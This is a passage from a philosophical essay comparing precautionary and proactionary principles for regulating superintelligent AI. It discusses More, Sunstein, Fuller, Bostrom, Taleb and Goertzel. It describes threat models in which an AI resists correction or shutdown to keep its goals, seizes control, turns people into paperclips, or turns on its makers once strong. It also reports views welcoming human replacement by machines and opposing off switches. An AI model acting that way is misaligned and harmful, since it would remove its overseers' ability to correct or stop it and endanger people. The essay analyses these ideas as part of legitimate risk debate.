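6. Restrictions are worth considering only if the potential harm is both significantly probable and severe. If the activity also has benefits, people should discount harms to which they could adapt. Any restriction should be proportionate.
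7. In choosing among restrictions, human and other intelligent life comes before other species, human health before purely environmental harm, and immediate threats before distant ones. People should prefer the measure with the highest expected value, giving priority to more certain threats and to irreversible or persistent effects.

More revised the text several times. Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), refers to nine component principles but lists ten. "Triage" and "symmetrical treatment" are new names for the third and fourth factors, whose wording hardly changed. Most of the additions concern procedure. Decision makers should use explicit forecasts and disinterested experts, keep their methods simple, hear from everyone affected, and set a trigger for revisiting the decision. They should also consider all reasonable alternatives, "including no action", a phrase More had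 earlier left out of the Wingspread sentence.

In November 2005 More sent the Extropians' email list an "almost-final" version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He had moved triage into the ranking of priorities, as one criterion alongside irreversibility, and added respect for people's different ways of making trade-offs. *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* (2008) asks for the narrowest restrictions that still work, and says the review should come soon enough for "effective and affordable corrective action", which matters a great deal if a technology might be impossible to recall.

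### A proposal to delay an AI system

Suppose a company is ready to launch an AI system that can design medicines and improve its own software. A government agency proposes a two-year delay so that outside researchers can work on keeping the system under control. Everyone agrees that a million people would die because of the delay, since new medicines would arrive later. The agency's experts estimate a 1 percent chance that the system kills everyone, and they think two years of work would halve that chance. The company correctly answers that no AI system has ever killed everyone.

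Under the first factor, the agency bears the burden of proof, so the company may launch if the evidence is inconclusive. The second excludes both a poll showing that the public is frightened and the company's optimism. The remaining evidence is a set of tests on weaker systems and the experts' disputed extrapolation from them.

The third factor favors the launch. Disease is a known and proven threat, while a lethal loss of control is hypothetical. Taken literally, this factor gives disease precedence however likely the experts think loss of control is.

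The fourth and fifth factors require the agency to weigh each of the million deaths from delay as heavily as a death caused by AI, and to look for substitutes. If narrower software could design half of the medicines in the meantime, the delay might cause 500,000 deaths instead. But even with the full million deaths, the delay would save more lives than it lost, because reducing the risk by half a percentage point saves an expected 40 million of the eight billion people now alive. A reduction of only 1 in 8,000 would be enough to break even.

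The sixth factor sets a threshold. Extinction is as severe as harm can be, and the discount for adaptation does not apply because nobody can adapt to extinction. A two-year delay to one product is also hardly disproportionate. But More gives no figure for a "significant" probability, so it is unclear whether a 1 percent chance qualifies.

The seventh factor applies only to the choice among restrictions. If the agency could enforce either the delay or new rules against using the system for fraud, the factor would support the rules because fraud is the more certain and immediate threat, and the delay because extinction is irreversible. It includes no weights for comparing these reasons.

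The result therefore depends on the first and third factors and on the threshold in the sixth. If the experts' estimate counts as evidence of a significant probability, the agency has met its burden and the arithmetic supports a delay, but if the estimate is merely hypothetical, the company launches. More's text gives no test for telling the two apart. The factors that most directly correct the faults he found in precaution, by counting lost benefits and treating natural deaths equally, do not rule out the delay.

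### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein had independently reached a conclusion close to More's. He argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because each of these creates some risk to health or the environment. In the example, someone who had to avoid every threat of harm could neither launch the system, which might kill everyone, nor delay it, which would leave sick people without medicines.

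Sunstein argues that people believe the precautionary principle guides them because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so the dangers of something new weigh more heavily than the benefits they would miss without it. They mistakenly think of nature as benign. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind and overlook others, and a vivid outcome can make them forget how unlikely it is. They also neglect the side effects of regulation. His account supports several of More's objections and adds a psychological explanation.

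But Sunstein's argument only partly supports More's. More saw the precautionary principle as biased towards the status quo, whereas Sunstein attributed the bias to the people who apply it selectively. Sunstein also wrote that regulators should not have to be certain of harm before acting, and that even a low risk may justify action. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein compares precaution to insurance and accepts spending heavily to guard against a small chance of complete disaster.

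More avoids the paralysis by making it the default to permit the technology when in doubt. This produces a decision but doesn't show that the decision is right. Someone who looks only at the harm done by regulators can overlook risks as easily as someone who looks only at the harm done by companies.

### Can the ranking handle an unprecedented catastrophe?

A catastrophe that has never happened cannot be a known and proven threat. If it would end humanity, nobody would survive to count it as one, which is the difficulty Bostrom had raised about learning by trial and error. It will also usually look distant until shortly before it happens. Such a catastrophe is therefore a low priority under More's preference for proven and immediate threats, regardless of how likely it is, but a high priority under his rule that irreversible effects come first.

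The conflict is easy to miss when the principle is stated briefly. Econlib (2007) praised the principle for taking opportunity cost seriously and listed triage and the ranking among its best parts. A reader commented that without the words "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal), the ranking could be "dangerously misleading".

With that qualification, the criteria no longer contradict each other. Between two equally certain threats, the irreversible one comes first, and between two irreversible threats, the more certain one does. But in the AI example, the threat that would end humanity is the less certain one, so the qualified criteria don't rank the two.

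A better solution is to treat "highest expectation value" as the governing rule. Certainty then matters because it affects the probability of a harm, and irreversibility matters because it affects the size of the harm. A 1 percent chance of extinction can therefore outrank a certain but much smaller loss. In 2005 More made triage one criterion among several, which fits this reading, although the later text does not require it.

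The tension can be resolved, but then triage is no longer an independent rule, and the Proactionary Principle becomes something close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis with the burden of proof on the regulator. That burden would still matter a great deal when nobody can agree on the probabilities, as with superintelligence.

### Narrower rules for catastrophic harm

Several writers have proposed precautionary rules that apply to fewer cases than the Wingspread statement and are harder to dismiss with More's objections.

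Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes a precautionary principle for irreversible harm whose size and likelihood regulators do not know. They should buy an "option", which means accepting some loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Delaying an AI system preserves that ability if the company can still launch it in two years but could not recall it once launched. A transhumanist can reply that death from disease is irreversible too. The option is worthwhile only if it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes, so the million deaths from disease still count.

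Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits come much later. And some dangers involve uncertainty, where people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

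The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed a rule for such uncertainty from the work of John Rawls. He recommends maximin, the choice of the option with the best worst case, but only under four conditions:

- nobody has reliable information about the probabilities;
- the decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes;
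- those outcomes are realistic threats, not merely imaginable ones.

The last condition answers More's complaint about far-fetched worst cases. The second concedes his point about benefits, but it is hard to meet in the case of AI because people who hope to escape ageing care enormously about the gains. Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), likewise says that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Gardiner's rule therefore gives little support to a permanent ban. It better supports a short delay, after which most people now alive could still enjoy the gains.

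Another possible rule is minimax regret, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as choosing the option with the smallest possible regret. Regret is the difference between what someone gets and the best they could have had in the same circumstances. If the AI system is safe, the agency's regret from delaying it is a million deaths. If the system is lethal and two years of work would have fixed it, the regret from launching is nearly eight billion deaths. The rule favors delay even though it gives lost benefits their full weight. However, it would also favor delay for any lethal danger anyone could invent, so it also needs Gardiner's condition that the threat be realistic.

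Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators often know something about the probabilities, and sometimes a range is enough. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. Similarly, if both sides accepted that the two-year delay would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 1,000, they could stop arguing about the exact figure, because the break-even point is 1 in 8,000. This doesn't help if the company insists that the reduction might be zero.

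For cases without usable probabilities, Sunstein recommends asking how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what people would lose by avoiding that worst case. He also wants regulators to consider the best cases, which might include "miracles". But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI among his examples. He accepts that people who follow this advice may take too many precautions. Max More would accept that less readily, because he counts excessive precaution as a cause of death.

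The bioethicist David Resnik offers the version closest to More's own. He recommends reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, where "reasonable" includes being effective, proportionate and cost-effective. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy with something known or a hypothesis that explains the evidence well. This covers dangers that are neither proven nor fanciful, which More's third factor does not. Under Resnik's rule, the agency would still have to explain how a system like this one could escape control, rather than rely on public fear, but the company could not rebut that explanation just by pointing out that no such system has escaped yet.

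## 2014–2016: Fuller's critique of Bostrom

Each side of the dispute published a major book in 2014. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made his fullest case that AI could destroy humanity. In *The Proactionary Imperative*, Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska turned More's principle into a political programme. Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, then criticised Bostrom directly in two essays. He thought Bostrom, a founder of contemporary transhumanism, had stopped thinking like a transhumanist.

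### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom argues that building a superintelligent AI would probably end in catastrophe unless people took great care over its goals. He considers other routes to superintelligence, but expects AI to get furthest because software is easy to copy, edit and expand. In an intelligence explosion, one project might outstrip all the others and impose its goals on the world. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) identifies two claims from which the danger follows. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI managing a factory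 has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Without any hostility to people, it turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips, because people might switch it off and their bodies and cities contain material it could use. Bostrom also examines possible safeguards, including AI that only answers questions, and finds most of the obvious ones surprisingly dangerous.

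### From permission to duty

Max More had written his proactionary principle to protect people who wanted to innovate. Fuller and Lipińska (2014), in *The proactionary imperative*, argued that the choice between precaution and proaction would replace left and right as the century's defining ideological division. They also gave the state a much larger role than most transhumanists wanted. Fuller (2018), in *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation*, argued that society should go from permitting innovation to having an obligation to promote it.

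In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview about the book, Fuller compares precaution to a doctor's oath to do no harm, extended to the whole environment. His own motto is closer to "no pain, no gain". When supporters of precaution see an irreversible loss, he thinks about how to compensate people for the damage. Like More, he would put the burden of proof on supporters of precaution. He also holds that no number of laboratory experiments, simulations or clinical trials can replace what people learn by trying something in the real world.

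In Futures Podcast's *Transhumanism and Risk w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, Fuller says that many people will die in transhumanist experiments. He complains that transhumanists instead talk as if only timid politicians and religious people were keeping them from paradise. He wants societies to treat volunteers for the experiments as they treat soldiers. Doctors would screen the volunteers, and the people who benefited from the research would pay for insurance and compensate the families of those who died.

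*God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, a review in Utopia or Dystopia, points out that Fuller and Lipińska assume, without showing, that looser rules on human experiments would speed up medicine. If that were true, the review argues, the Soviet Union or China should have had some of the most advanced medicine in the world. In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith object that citizens' knowledge varies too much for all of them to make informed decisions about the science they were supposed to help steer. Both reviews express unease about a chapter that tries to rehabilitate eugenics, although David and Meredith welcome the attempt to make access to enhancement fair.

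The bargain does not transfer from medicine to superintelligence. A volunteer in a drug trial accepts a risk to her own life, and her family can receive the compensation if she dies. If launching a superintelligence might kill everyone, the risk also falls on people who refused it. After extinction, both compensation and the liability that More favoured would be impossible.

### "Un-transhumanist in spirit"

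Fuller published his first essay on Bostrom, *Why Superintelligence May Not Help Us Think about Existential Risks — or Transhumanism*, on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog in September 2014. A year later it reached a larger transhumanist audience through the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded. Fuller followed it with a second essay for the IEET in March 2016.

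Fuller found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat and not as an opportunity. Bostrom asks how to prevent the worst consequences of superintelligence, while a proactionary thinker would ask what new prospects the upheaval might open. Fuller suspected that the paperclip example had led Bostrom to this focus, since anyone who starts by imagining a machine that destroys humanity almost incidentally will naturally think about little besides that danger.

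But the paperclip example only illustrates the argument. Someone who finds it silly still has to explain why a very capable AI would have goals that suit people, or why it would not seek power to achieve the goals it has. Bostrom also considered the benefits of AI. Brundage quotes a passage in which Bostrom gives "extremely good outcomes" a significant chance alongside human extinction. Fuller acknowledges in the second IEET essay that Bostrom doesn't want to stop AI research and thinks people can avoid the worst if they act now.

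Fuller also compares existential risk to Pascal's wager, as More had done in answering Joy. He says that in both, an enormous outcome makes up for a very low probability. But Bostrom's case does not depend on a tiny probability. In 2002 he put the overall risk of existential disaster at 25 percent or more, and in *Superintelligence* he treats catastrophe as a plausible default. Fuller may think these estimates are far too high, and he may be right, but that is a disagreement about the odds, which he could argue without the comparison to Pascal.

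### Would some people survive?

Fuller thinks a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, generalising from the worst forecasts about climate change. In 2016 he writes that people are neither powerful enough to build a weapon that kills everyone nor so weak that they could not recover from the mistakes they make in the ordinary course of science.

This is plausible for most dangers. People live on every continent in very different conditions, so a flood, a famine or even a nuclear war would probably miss some of them. A hostile or indifferent superintelligence is different because it could respond to what the survivors did. If it regarded people as an obstacle, it might look for those who had escaped. Fuller's claim that humans cannot build a weapon capable of killing everyone therefore assumes much of what he needs to show, namely that they cannot build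 an agent more capable than themselves or that such an agent would leave some of them alone.

Brundage's review contains better arguments for Fuller's conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds up its progress, which casts doubt on Bostrom's picture of a sudden acceleration. If they are right, several AI systems of similar ability would probably exist at once, and the failure of any one of them might well be survivable. Brundage thinks Bostrom's book leaves the question open.

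Even if a partial catastrophe is likelier than extinction, it may not deserve more attention. If there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills half of eight billion people and a 1 percent chance of one that kills them all, the expected deaths are 400 million and 80 million. Someone who counts only people now alive should then worry more about the partial disaster, but someone who also counts future generations would probably worry more about extinction, for the reason Parfit gave in comparing his two wars. Fuller's argument about likelihood is therefore much stronger on the person-affecting view than on the one Bostrom used to set his priorities.

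Fuller borrows the phrase "risk intelligence" from the psychologist Dylan Evans and uses it for people's capacity to improve their lives under radical uncertainty. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) makes a related complaint about which risks get attention. He accepts that superintelligent machines could be dangerous but thinks many other risks are more pressing and more probable. He also reports the usual answer, that those risks already receive plenty of discussion and that a danger to everyone deserves some thought even if it is improbable.

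### Herman Kahn and the day after

Fuller models his thinking about catastrophe on Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the military during the Cold War. Kahn made his name by "thinking the unthinkable", which meant asking in detail what would happen after a thermonuclear war. In Fuller's account, Kahn imagined a quarter to a half of the world's population dead and asked how the survivors would rebuild. He wanted people to develop the technologies for rebuilding before such a war happened. Fuller adds that this was politically easier than trying to prevent the war, for instance by giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally.

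Fuller even expects survivors of a catastrophe to have an advantage. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron observed that countries that industrialise late can do so faster, because they learn from the pioneers without repeating each step. Fuller thinks humanity would be in a similar position after a catastrophe, since it could keep the knowledge of the old world and drop the customs and investments that had held it back. In his 2018 article, he gives the examples of West Germany and Japan, which lost the Second World War and were economic leaders by the 1960s.

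Fuller adds in the same article that the record of human knowledge would have to survive more or less intact, and admits that this is "not a trivial assumption". But the precedents also depended on other economies. Gerschenkron's latecomers could buy machines from countries that were ahead of them, and West Germany and Japan rebuilt with aid and trade from an American economy that the war had not damaged. After a worldwide catastrophe, no country would be ahead, and there might be no undamaged economy to trade with.

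Kahn's question also makes less sense when the catastrophe is a superintelligence. On the day after a nuclear war, the bombs that exploded are gone and the survivors can start to rebuild, but an AI that had seized control would still be there, with as much reason to prevent a recovery as it had to seize control. Adaptation requires both survivors and some freedom to act. Bostrom defined existential risks as disasters that leave people without one or the other, so a disaster that people recover from is not existential by his definition.

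### Does preparation pay if nothing happens?

Fuller's most attractive argument is that good preparation benefits humanity even, or especially, if the disaster never comes. He traces several peacetime benefits to the Cold War, including the internet and the wealth of Silicon Valley, which grew with heavy federal funding. He also credits Kahn's picture of a world after nuclear war with encouraging racially mixed marriages, accessible surroundings for disabled people, and the "do more with less" attitude of the environmental movement. In the first IEET essay, he compares such preparation to a vaccine, which turns a potential harm into a benefit.

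Fuller's account of the internet treats two separate projects as one. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a distributed communications network that could keep working after a nuclear attack, but nobody built it as he had proposed. Later that decade the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, mainly so that researchers in different places could share expensive computers. Its designers drew on Baran's ideas, and military users later cared about robustness, so planning for nuclear war contributed something to the network but was not the reason it existed. The usual history supports a weaker lesson than Fuller's, that generous public spending on research can produce benefits nobody planned.

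Fuller would also need to compare these benefits with what the same money and talent could have produced elsewhere. If governments had spent as much directly on computing, medicine and accessible buildings, they might have had more of all three. He can reply that legislators would never have approved the money in peacetime, because the prospect of better computers doesn't persuade them as fear does. That may be true, but it is a claim about politics that the existence of Silicon Valley doesn't prove.

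More seriously, the Cold War could have ended differently. Fuller writes that it succeeded on its own terms because none of the worst scenarios happened. But suppose the policies of the time carried a one-in-three chance of a war that killed everyone. Anyone alive afterwards to judge those policies would find that no such war had happened, so their survival is weak evidence that the policies were wise. The absence of any nuclear war is still some evidence, because most nuclear wars would have left survivors. A fair assessment would also count near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and efforts at prevention. Besides preparing for the aftermath of a war, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed treaties to limit nuclear tests and missiles.

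Another difficulty for Fuller is that alignment work fits his description of worthwhile preparation very well. According to Brundage, Bostrom's book contains useful lessons about designing less powerful AI even if superintelligence never arrives. A method that stops a hospital's software from falsifying pain scores is valuable whether or not a later system would have killed anyone. If Fuller wants preparation that is useful in every case, he has a reason to support some of the research that Bostrom recommends.

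### Antifragility and ruin

Fuller also borrows the term "antifragility" from the writer and risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb. Something is antifragile if it gains from shocks, as muscles gain from exercise. Fuller applies the idea to humanity, which he expects to extend its abilities under pressure.

Taleb does not think that every kind of pressure is useful. In October 2014, a month after Fuller's essay first appeared, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defended precaution in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, but only for actions that could cause ruin, meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and destroy it irreversibly. They argue that anyone proposing such an action must show with near certainty that it is safe. For local and limited harm they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and they agree that progress comes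 from tinkering and small mistakes. Like Bostrom in 2002, they point out that trial and error stops working when the whole system fails.

They support this with a result from the mathematics of gambling. If an action carries a probability *p* of ruin and people repeat it *n* times independently, the chance that it ruins them at some point is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at one in ten thousand, a single attempt looks reasonable, but the chance of ruin is about 63 percent after 10,000 attempts and over 99 percent after 50,000. A person who accepts each risk because it is small will therefore almost certainly be ruined eventually. Taleb and colleagues also warn against taking comfort from earlier successes. Just as one player's survival does not show that Russian roulette is safe, many harmless trials prove little when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

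Taleb and colleagues answer two of Fuller's points. In a 2013 Guardian essay, Fuller joked that scientists who predict the world will end in fifty years will have discarded their model within twenty-five. He concluded that advocates of precaution trust today's science too much. Taleb and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same doubts. They argue that a model could be wrong in either direction, and that when one of the possible errors ends in ruin, greater uncertainty is a reason for greater care. They also reject any comparison between risking one's own life and risking civilisation, and Fuller's comparison with soldiers is weak because it depends on one.

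However, the argument is weaker for superintelligence than it might appear, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If the first launch of a powerful AI carried a 1 percent risk and each later launch carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2 percent however many launches there were. Developers who learned quickly enough could therefore take repeated risks without making ruin inevitable, if they survived the first few.

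Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so that no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. But humanity will die out eventually, so extinction now would destroy an enormous but finite future. The rule also gives no answer when every option carries some risk of ruin. If refusing to build superintelligence left people exposed to an engineered plague that it could have stopped, building it and refusing to build it would both have infinite expected harm. Taleb and colleagues would probably distrust that defence of superintelligence, because they warn that adding something new to ward off a threat often creates another. They prefer to remove the source of the danger.

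Their paper is about genetically modified crops and nuclear power, not AI. They would ban or severely limit the crops because modified plants can spread and interbreed, but would assess small amounts of nuclear power in the usual way because an accident stays local. A capable AI that could copy itself across computer networks seems to belong with the crops. But many people who know the evidence think the crops come nowhere near threatening ruin, and how the theory treats a technology depends on whether it is classed as such a threat. Fuller can consistently accept the whole theory and deny that superintelligence threatens ruin. He can't use antifragility as a reason for denying it, because the theory he borrowed the word from applies only to shocks that something survives.

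### Reliable and maintainable designs

In the 2016 essay, Fuller borrows a distinction from archaeologists who study hunting weapons. A reliable tool is strong enough to withstand every stress its maker expects, most of which never occur. A maintainable tool is simpler and may break more easily, but its owner can quickly replace the broken part. Fuller wants societies to be maintainable, since the worst disasters are likely to be ones that nobody predicted. He is especially concerned about trends that are harmless on their own but dangerous in combination.

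Fuller's terms shift between the two essays. In 2015 he praised the Cold War for "overdesign", meaning preparing for the worst and benefiting anyway. In 2016 he used "overdesigned" for the reliable tools he likes less, and treated the Cold War as a model of maintainability. His preference for maintainability over reliability is still sensible, because a city that depends on one perfectly engineered power station is in more trouble when something unexpected happens than a city with several ordinary ones and a supply of spare parts.

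But a maintainable tool is useful only to someone who has time to repair it. A hunter can fit a new point to a spear that broke against a rock, but may not get the chance if it broke against a charging bear. So engineers usually want both maintainability and reliability where failure would be deadly. An aircraft has parts that mechanics can easily replace on the ground, and wings that must not fail in flight.

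A maintainable AI system is one that people can inspect, correct and switch off when it goes wrong. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would resist these repairs, because a corrected system would no longer pursue that goal. Fuller's preference for maintainable systems therefore implies that developers would have to solve a large part of the alignment problem before building powerful AI, which he may not have intended.

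### Where are the cyborgs?

Fuller thinks Bostrom draws too sharp a line between people and machines. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" he asks in the first IEET essay. He compares Bostrom unfavourably with science fiction, which had moved on from the rebellious robots of Karel Čapek's 1920 play to the blended humans and computers of William Gibson's novels. Fuller says that being human means having a certain kind of mind, and that this mind might one day exist outside the body of an upright ape. He says Bostrom refuses to consider this.

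That charge is wrong. As Brundage describes, *Superintelligence* discusses links between brains and computers, genetic enhancement, copies of human brains running on faster hardware, and large networks of people and machines. Bostrom considered these routes to superintelligence and concluded that AI would probably overtake them. In his 2013 paper he had also counted intelligent descendants of humans as part of humanity, whatever their bodies were like.

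The remaining disagreement is about timing, much like the one between More and Yudkowsky in the 1990s. If people gradually merge with their machines, no separate superintelligence ever confronts unaided humans, and Fuller's confidence in human adaptability is easier to share. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes as a sceptic about Bostrom's assumptions, gave one reason to expect this. He suggested, only as a hypothesis, that intelligence might run into a wall of rapidly growing complexity. Computers might then become as smart as humans, with faster access to much more knowledge, but by that time people might have the same access.

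However, cyborgs will arrive too late to help if AI develops faster than the technology for joining it to people, and Fuller gives no reason to expect the cyborgs first. It is also uncertain whether people should mind if something other than *Homo sapiens* succeeds them, but a person can welcome non-human descendants and still object to an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

### Values that change afterwards

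Fuller ends his first essay with what he considers the main existential risk, which he calls adaptive preference formation. People come to want the kind of world they think most likely, because wanting it makes them feel secure. He argues that societies have absorbed new technologies this way throughout history. People change their lives to suit an innovation whose costs and benefits nobody could calculate beforehand, and the innovation counts as a success if they come to value the result, perhaps a generation later.

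This argument has some merit. Many people found the first heart transplants and test-tube babies disturbing, and far fewer do now. If transhumanists had let the original reaction settle the matter, they would have lost medicine that most people are glad to have. People today may therefore be poor judges of what later people will find worthwhile, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on somebody's judgement of which development is "desirable".

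But approval after the fact is a poor test if people would have approved of almost anything. Suppose a government bans the poor from higher education, and forty years later most poor families say they never wanted it. Their contentment doesn't show that the ban was good for them, because they learned to want what they could get. By Fuller's own account, survivors of a great upheaval would adjust their values in the same way. An outsider could then learn very little from their approval about whether a different policy would have been better.

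Fuller partly recognises the problem. He concedes that people who did not survive the transition, or who had formed their values before it, need not share the favourable verdict. He repeats the point in the 2018 article, where he writes that destruction is creative only to "those empowered in its wake" and admits that his position comes very close to treating material harm as a failure of imagination. These concessions weaken his position more than he acknowledges. A policy that killed a third of humanity and pleased the descendants of the rest would pass his test, and the only people with a clear reason to object would be dead. After extinction nobody would be left to give a verdict, so the test cannot be applied to the case that worries Bostrom.

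### The case for planning recovery

Fuller's essays fail to refute Bostrom, mainly because each step assumes that somebody survives the disaster. They work much better as advice about survivable disasters, and advanced AI could cause plenty of those. An AI system might shut down a region's electricity, corrupt its bank records or help a terrorist spread a disease without threatening human survival. Asking Kahn's question in advance is useful for such cases. Hospitals could practise working without their software, banks could keep records that no networked system can alter, and power companies could store replacement transformers.

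To find out what to protect, the 2016 essay proposes that social scientists describe possible combinations of trends to experts and members of the public and ask them what of value would be lost in each. Policymakers would then look for ways to recover those things or strengthen them in a new form. In his 2018 article, Fuller developed this into what he called "precipitatory governance". The approach is based on the assumption that some harm will occur whatever people do, and aims to get the most good out of it. If the planet is going to warm by two degrees, for example, investors should identify the industries and institutions that will not survive and begin replacing them now. Fuller also describes the approach as insurance for innovation, since people without a recovery plan may turn against technology altogether after a major accident.

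The preparations Fuller recommends are compatible with precaution. Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles, despite appearances, differ little when people use them to make public policy. Fuller replies that he keeps them apart to be clear about values. But a government can fund research into controlling AI and also stockpile food. On Bostrom's definition, a catastrophe that kills most people is existential only if the survivors never recover. Seed banks, protected archives and spare machinery therefore reduce existential risk as well as suffering, which gives Bostrom good reason to want them too.

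Such plans have one danger, which critics of nuclear civil defence raised in Kahn's time. Leaders who believe their country can recover from a war may be more willing to risk one. An AI company with an excellent plan for recovering from a disaster might likewise launch a system it would otherwise have held back, and the plan would be useless if the system caused a disaster that made recovery impossible.

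## 2015–2026: Would replacement by artificial minds be a loss?

Fuller and Bostrom disagreed about how likely human extinction is, but neither welcomed it. Some people who expect superintelligence would welcome extinction, at least under certain conditions. Suppose that in 2200 no humans are left, but machines descended from today's AI systems are exploring the galaxy, composing music and enjoying their lives. Bostrom counts intelligent descendants of humans as part of humanity, so by his definition this future could be a success rather than an existential catastrophe only if minds that people built count as descendants.

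A single probability of catastrophe doesn't show this disagreement. Two people who both put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent may disagree about how much of that 10 percent is bad. For this reason, *varieties of doom* rejects stating a single number publicly and separates seven layers of doom that differ morally. The outermost layer is a world in which machines satisfy every human desire at least as well as other people do. The disagreement also affects policy. Qureshi reports the writer Jasmine Sun's worry that it is hard to advance safety policy if prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control.

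### Mind children

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whom Joy had quoted on robots outcompeting people, gave the idea its most familiar name in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He saw intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds. He expected them to work for people for a time and then go their own way, while humans, their ageing parents, faded out. In the same book he imagined a robot surgeon that copies a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, so that people could join their machine children.

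The comparison is appealing because every generation of parents gives way to its children, and nobody calls that extinction. But most children outlive their parents without killing them, and they resemble their parents in ways nobody had to design, such as feeling pain and getting lonely. An AI will have such traits only if its design or training happens to produce them.

Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025, made a recent version of the argument when he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who coined the term "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Parents have no such button, but the police can stop a grown child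 who attacks people. Someone who finds an off switch cruel can still want some way to stop an AI from doing harm.

### Goertzel's reading of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was developing an open-source system called OpenCog, made a longer case for trusting the new minds. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, treats Bostrom as a more careful and academic version of Yudkowsky. He summarises their common view in six steps:

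1. The known laws of physics very probably allow superintelligence.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it.
3. People will usually find it very hard to predict how such a machine develops.
4. A human-level AI that starts with human-friendly goals and freely modifies itself will probably stop pursuing them.
5. It will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values.
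6. This would quite likely end the human race, because the AI would have no more reason to care about people than builders have to care about ants on a construction site.

Goertzel tends to agree with the first four steps, partly accepts the fifth and largely rejects the sixth. The fourth step is an odd summary of Bostrom's view, because his instrumental convergence thesis predicts that a capable AI would protect its goals from change. Goertzel expects the goals to change and finds this more reassuring than alarming.

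Goertzel's main complaint is that Bostrom shows a disaster to be possible and then writes as if it were likely. Bostrom's book has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" but none on whether the default outcome is utopia. People at Yudkowsky's institute often argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel answers that people will design the first human-level AI, teach it and live with it, rather than pick it at random, and that its descendants will develop from that starting point. He also suggests experiments with weaker systems to find out under what conditions an AI that behaves well while weak later turns on its makers.

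This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the range of possible minds. It doesn't show that the danger is small, since designers with a sensible starting point can still make mistakes. Goertzel thinks building advanced AI now will probably do more good than harm, but he admits he can't prove this and calls it an intuition.

### Would a brilliant mind keep a stupid goal?

Goertzel argues that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence and goals can vary independently, is true at most "in principle". He compares it to thermodynamics, which also allows, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a robot chicken, though nobody worries about that. He wants to know which goals will accompany which kinds of intelligence in practice, and considers it very unlikely that a superintelligent mind would devote itself to anything as stupid as making paperclips. Weinbaum,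 whose theory Goertzel favours, goes further, arguing that competence and goals develop together and cannot seriously be separated.

But a goal is stupid only by some standard, and an AI that cares only about paperclips makes no mistake by its own. Greater intelligence would only help it make more paperclips. Abilities and goals develop together, but they did so in humans too, and humans still wiped out the dodo, so this offers little reassurance.

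The orthogonality thesis is therefore more modest than either side sometimes suggests. It undermines the hope that a superintelligence would want good things just because it was so intelligent, a view Yudkowsky held as a teenager. But it does not show that a real AI will have a terrible goal, and training may well make some goals much more likely than others.

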